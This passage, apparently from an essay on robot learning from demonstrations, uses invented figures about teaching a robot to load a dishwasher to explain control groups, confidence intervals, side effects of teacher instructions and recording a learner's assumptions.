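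Here is how this could work, with invented figures. A company wants a robot to learn to load a dishwasher from 1,000 people. A computer randomly selects 900 of them to read the instruction "Show the robot everything that matters for safety". The other 100 are asked only to load the machine as they would at home. The company then counts how many people place the knives point down, which is safer but slower:

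| Group | Knives point down | What a literal learner infers (noise of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 uninstructed people | 40% | Point down is worth 0.41 points less than point up |
| 900 instructed people | 70% | Point down is worth 0.85 points more than point up |

The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 20 to 40, so the instruction clearly changed what people did. It also reversed what the robot would learn. Leaving a tenth of the people uninstructed was enough to show this. With ten people in each group, as in several of the trials of teaching guidance, the interval would have been roughly −12 to 72 points, and the company couldn't have ruled out chance.

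Random selection matters because careful people might be more likely to read an optional instruction, and they might place their knives point down anyway.

The comparison can't show which group gave the better lesson. To find out, the company could give photographs of the loaded dishwashers to people who haven't seen the instruction, and ask which result they would want from a robot at home. If 72 per cent choose the one with the knives pointing down, the instruction probably helped, because it led people to demonstrate what they want rather than what they do in a hurry. If only 38 per cent choose it, the instruction distorted the lesson.

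The company should also compare behaviour that the instruction doesn't mention. Suppose 60 per cent of the uninstructed people keep the glasses from touching each other, but only 45 per cent of the instructed people do. A test covering only the knives would miss this difference. The instruction may have shifted people's attention from the glasses to the knives, much as people in Merker and colleagues' study seemed to become less careful about other goals after a robot asked about one of them.

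The record of the learner's assumptions matters when someone reuses the data. A learner that knows about the instruction could assume that the instruction makes placing the knives point down worth an extra 1.25 points to the teacher, the difference between the two inferred values. It would then subtract this amount and infer the same preference from instructed and uninstructed people. This correction would be sensible if the photographs had shown that the instruction distorted the lesson, but it would discard the improvement if the instruction had helped. An engineer who later finds the recordings without this history couldn't tell whether to make the correction.

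The uninstructed people should also be new to teaching the robot, because former teachers may keep up the behaviour they adopted to teach it, as people did in the bargaining experiments.
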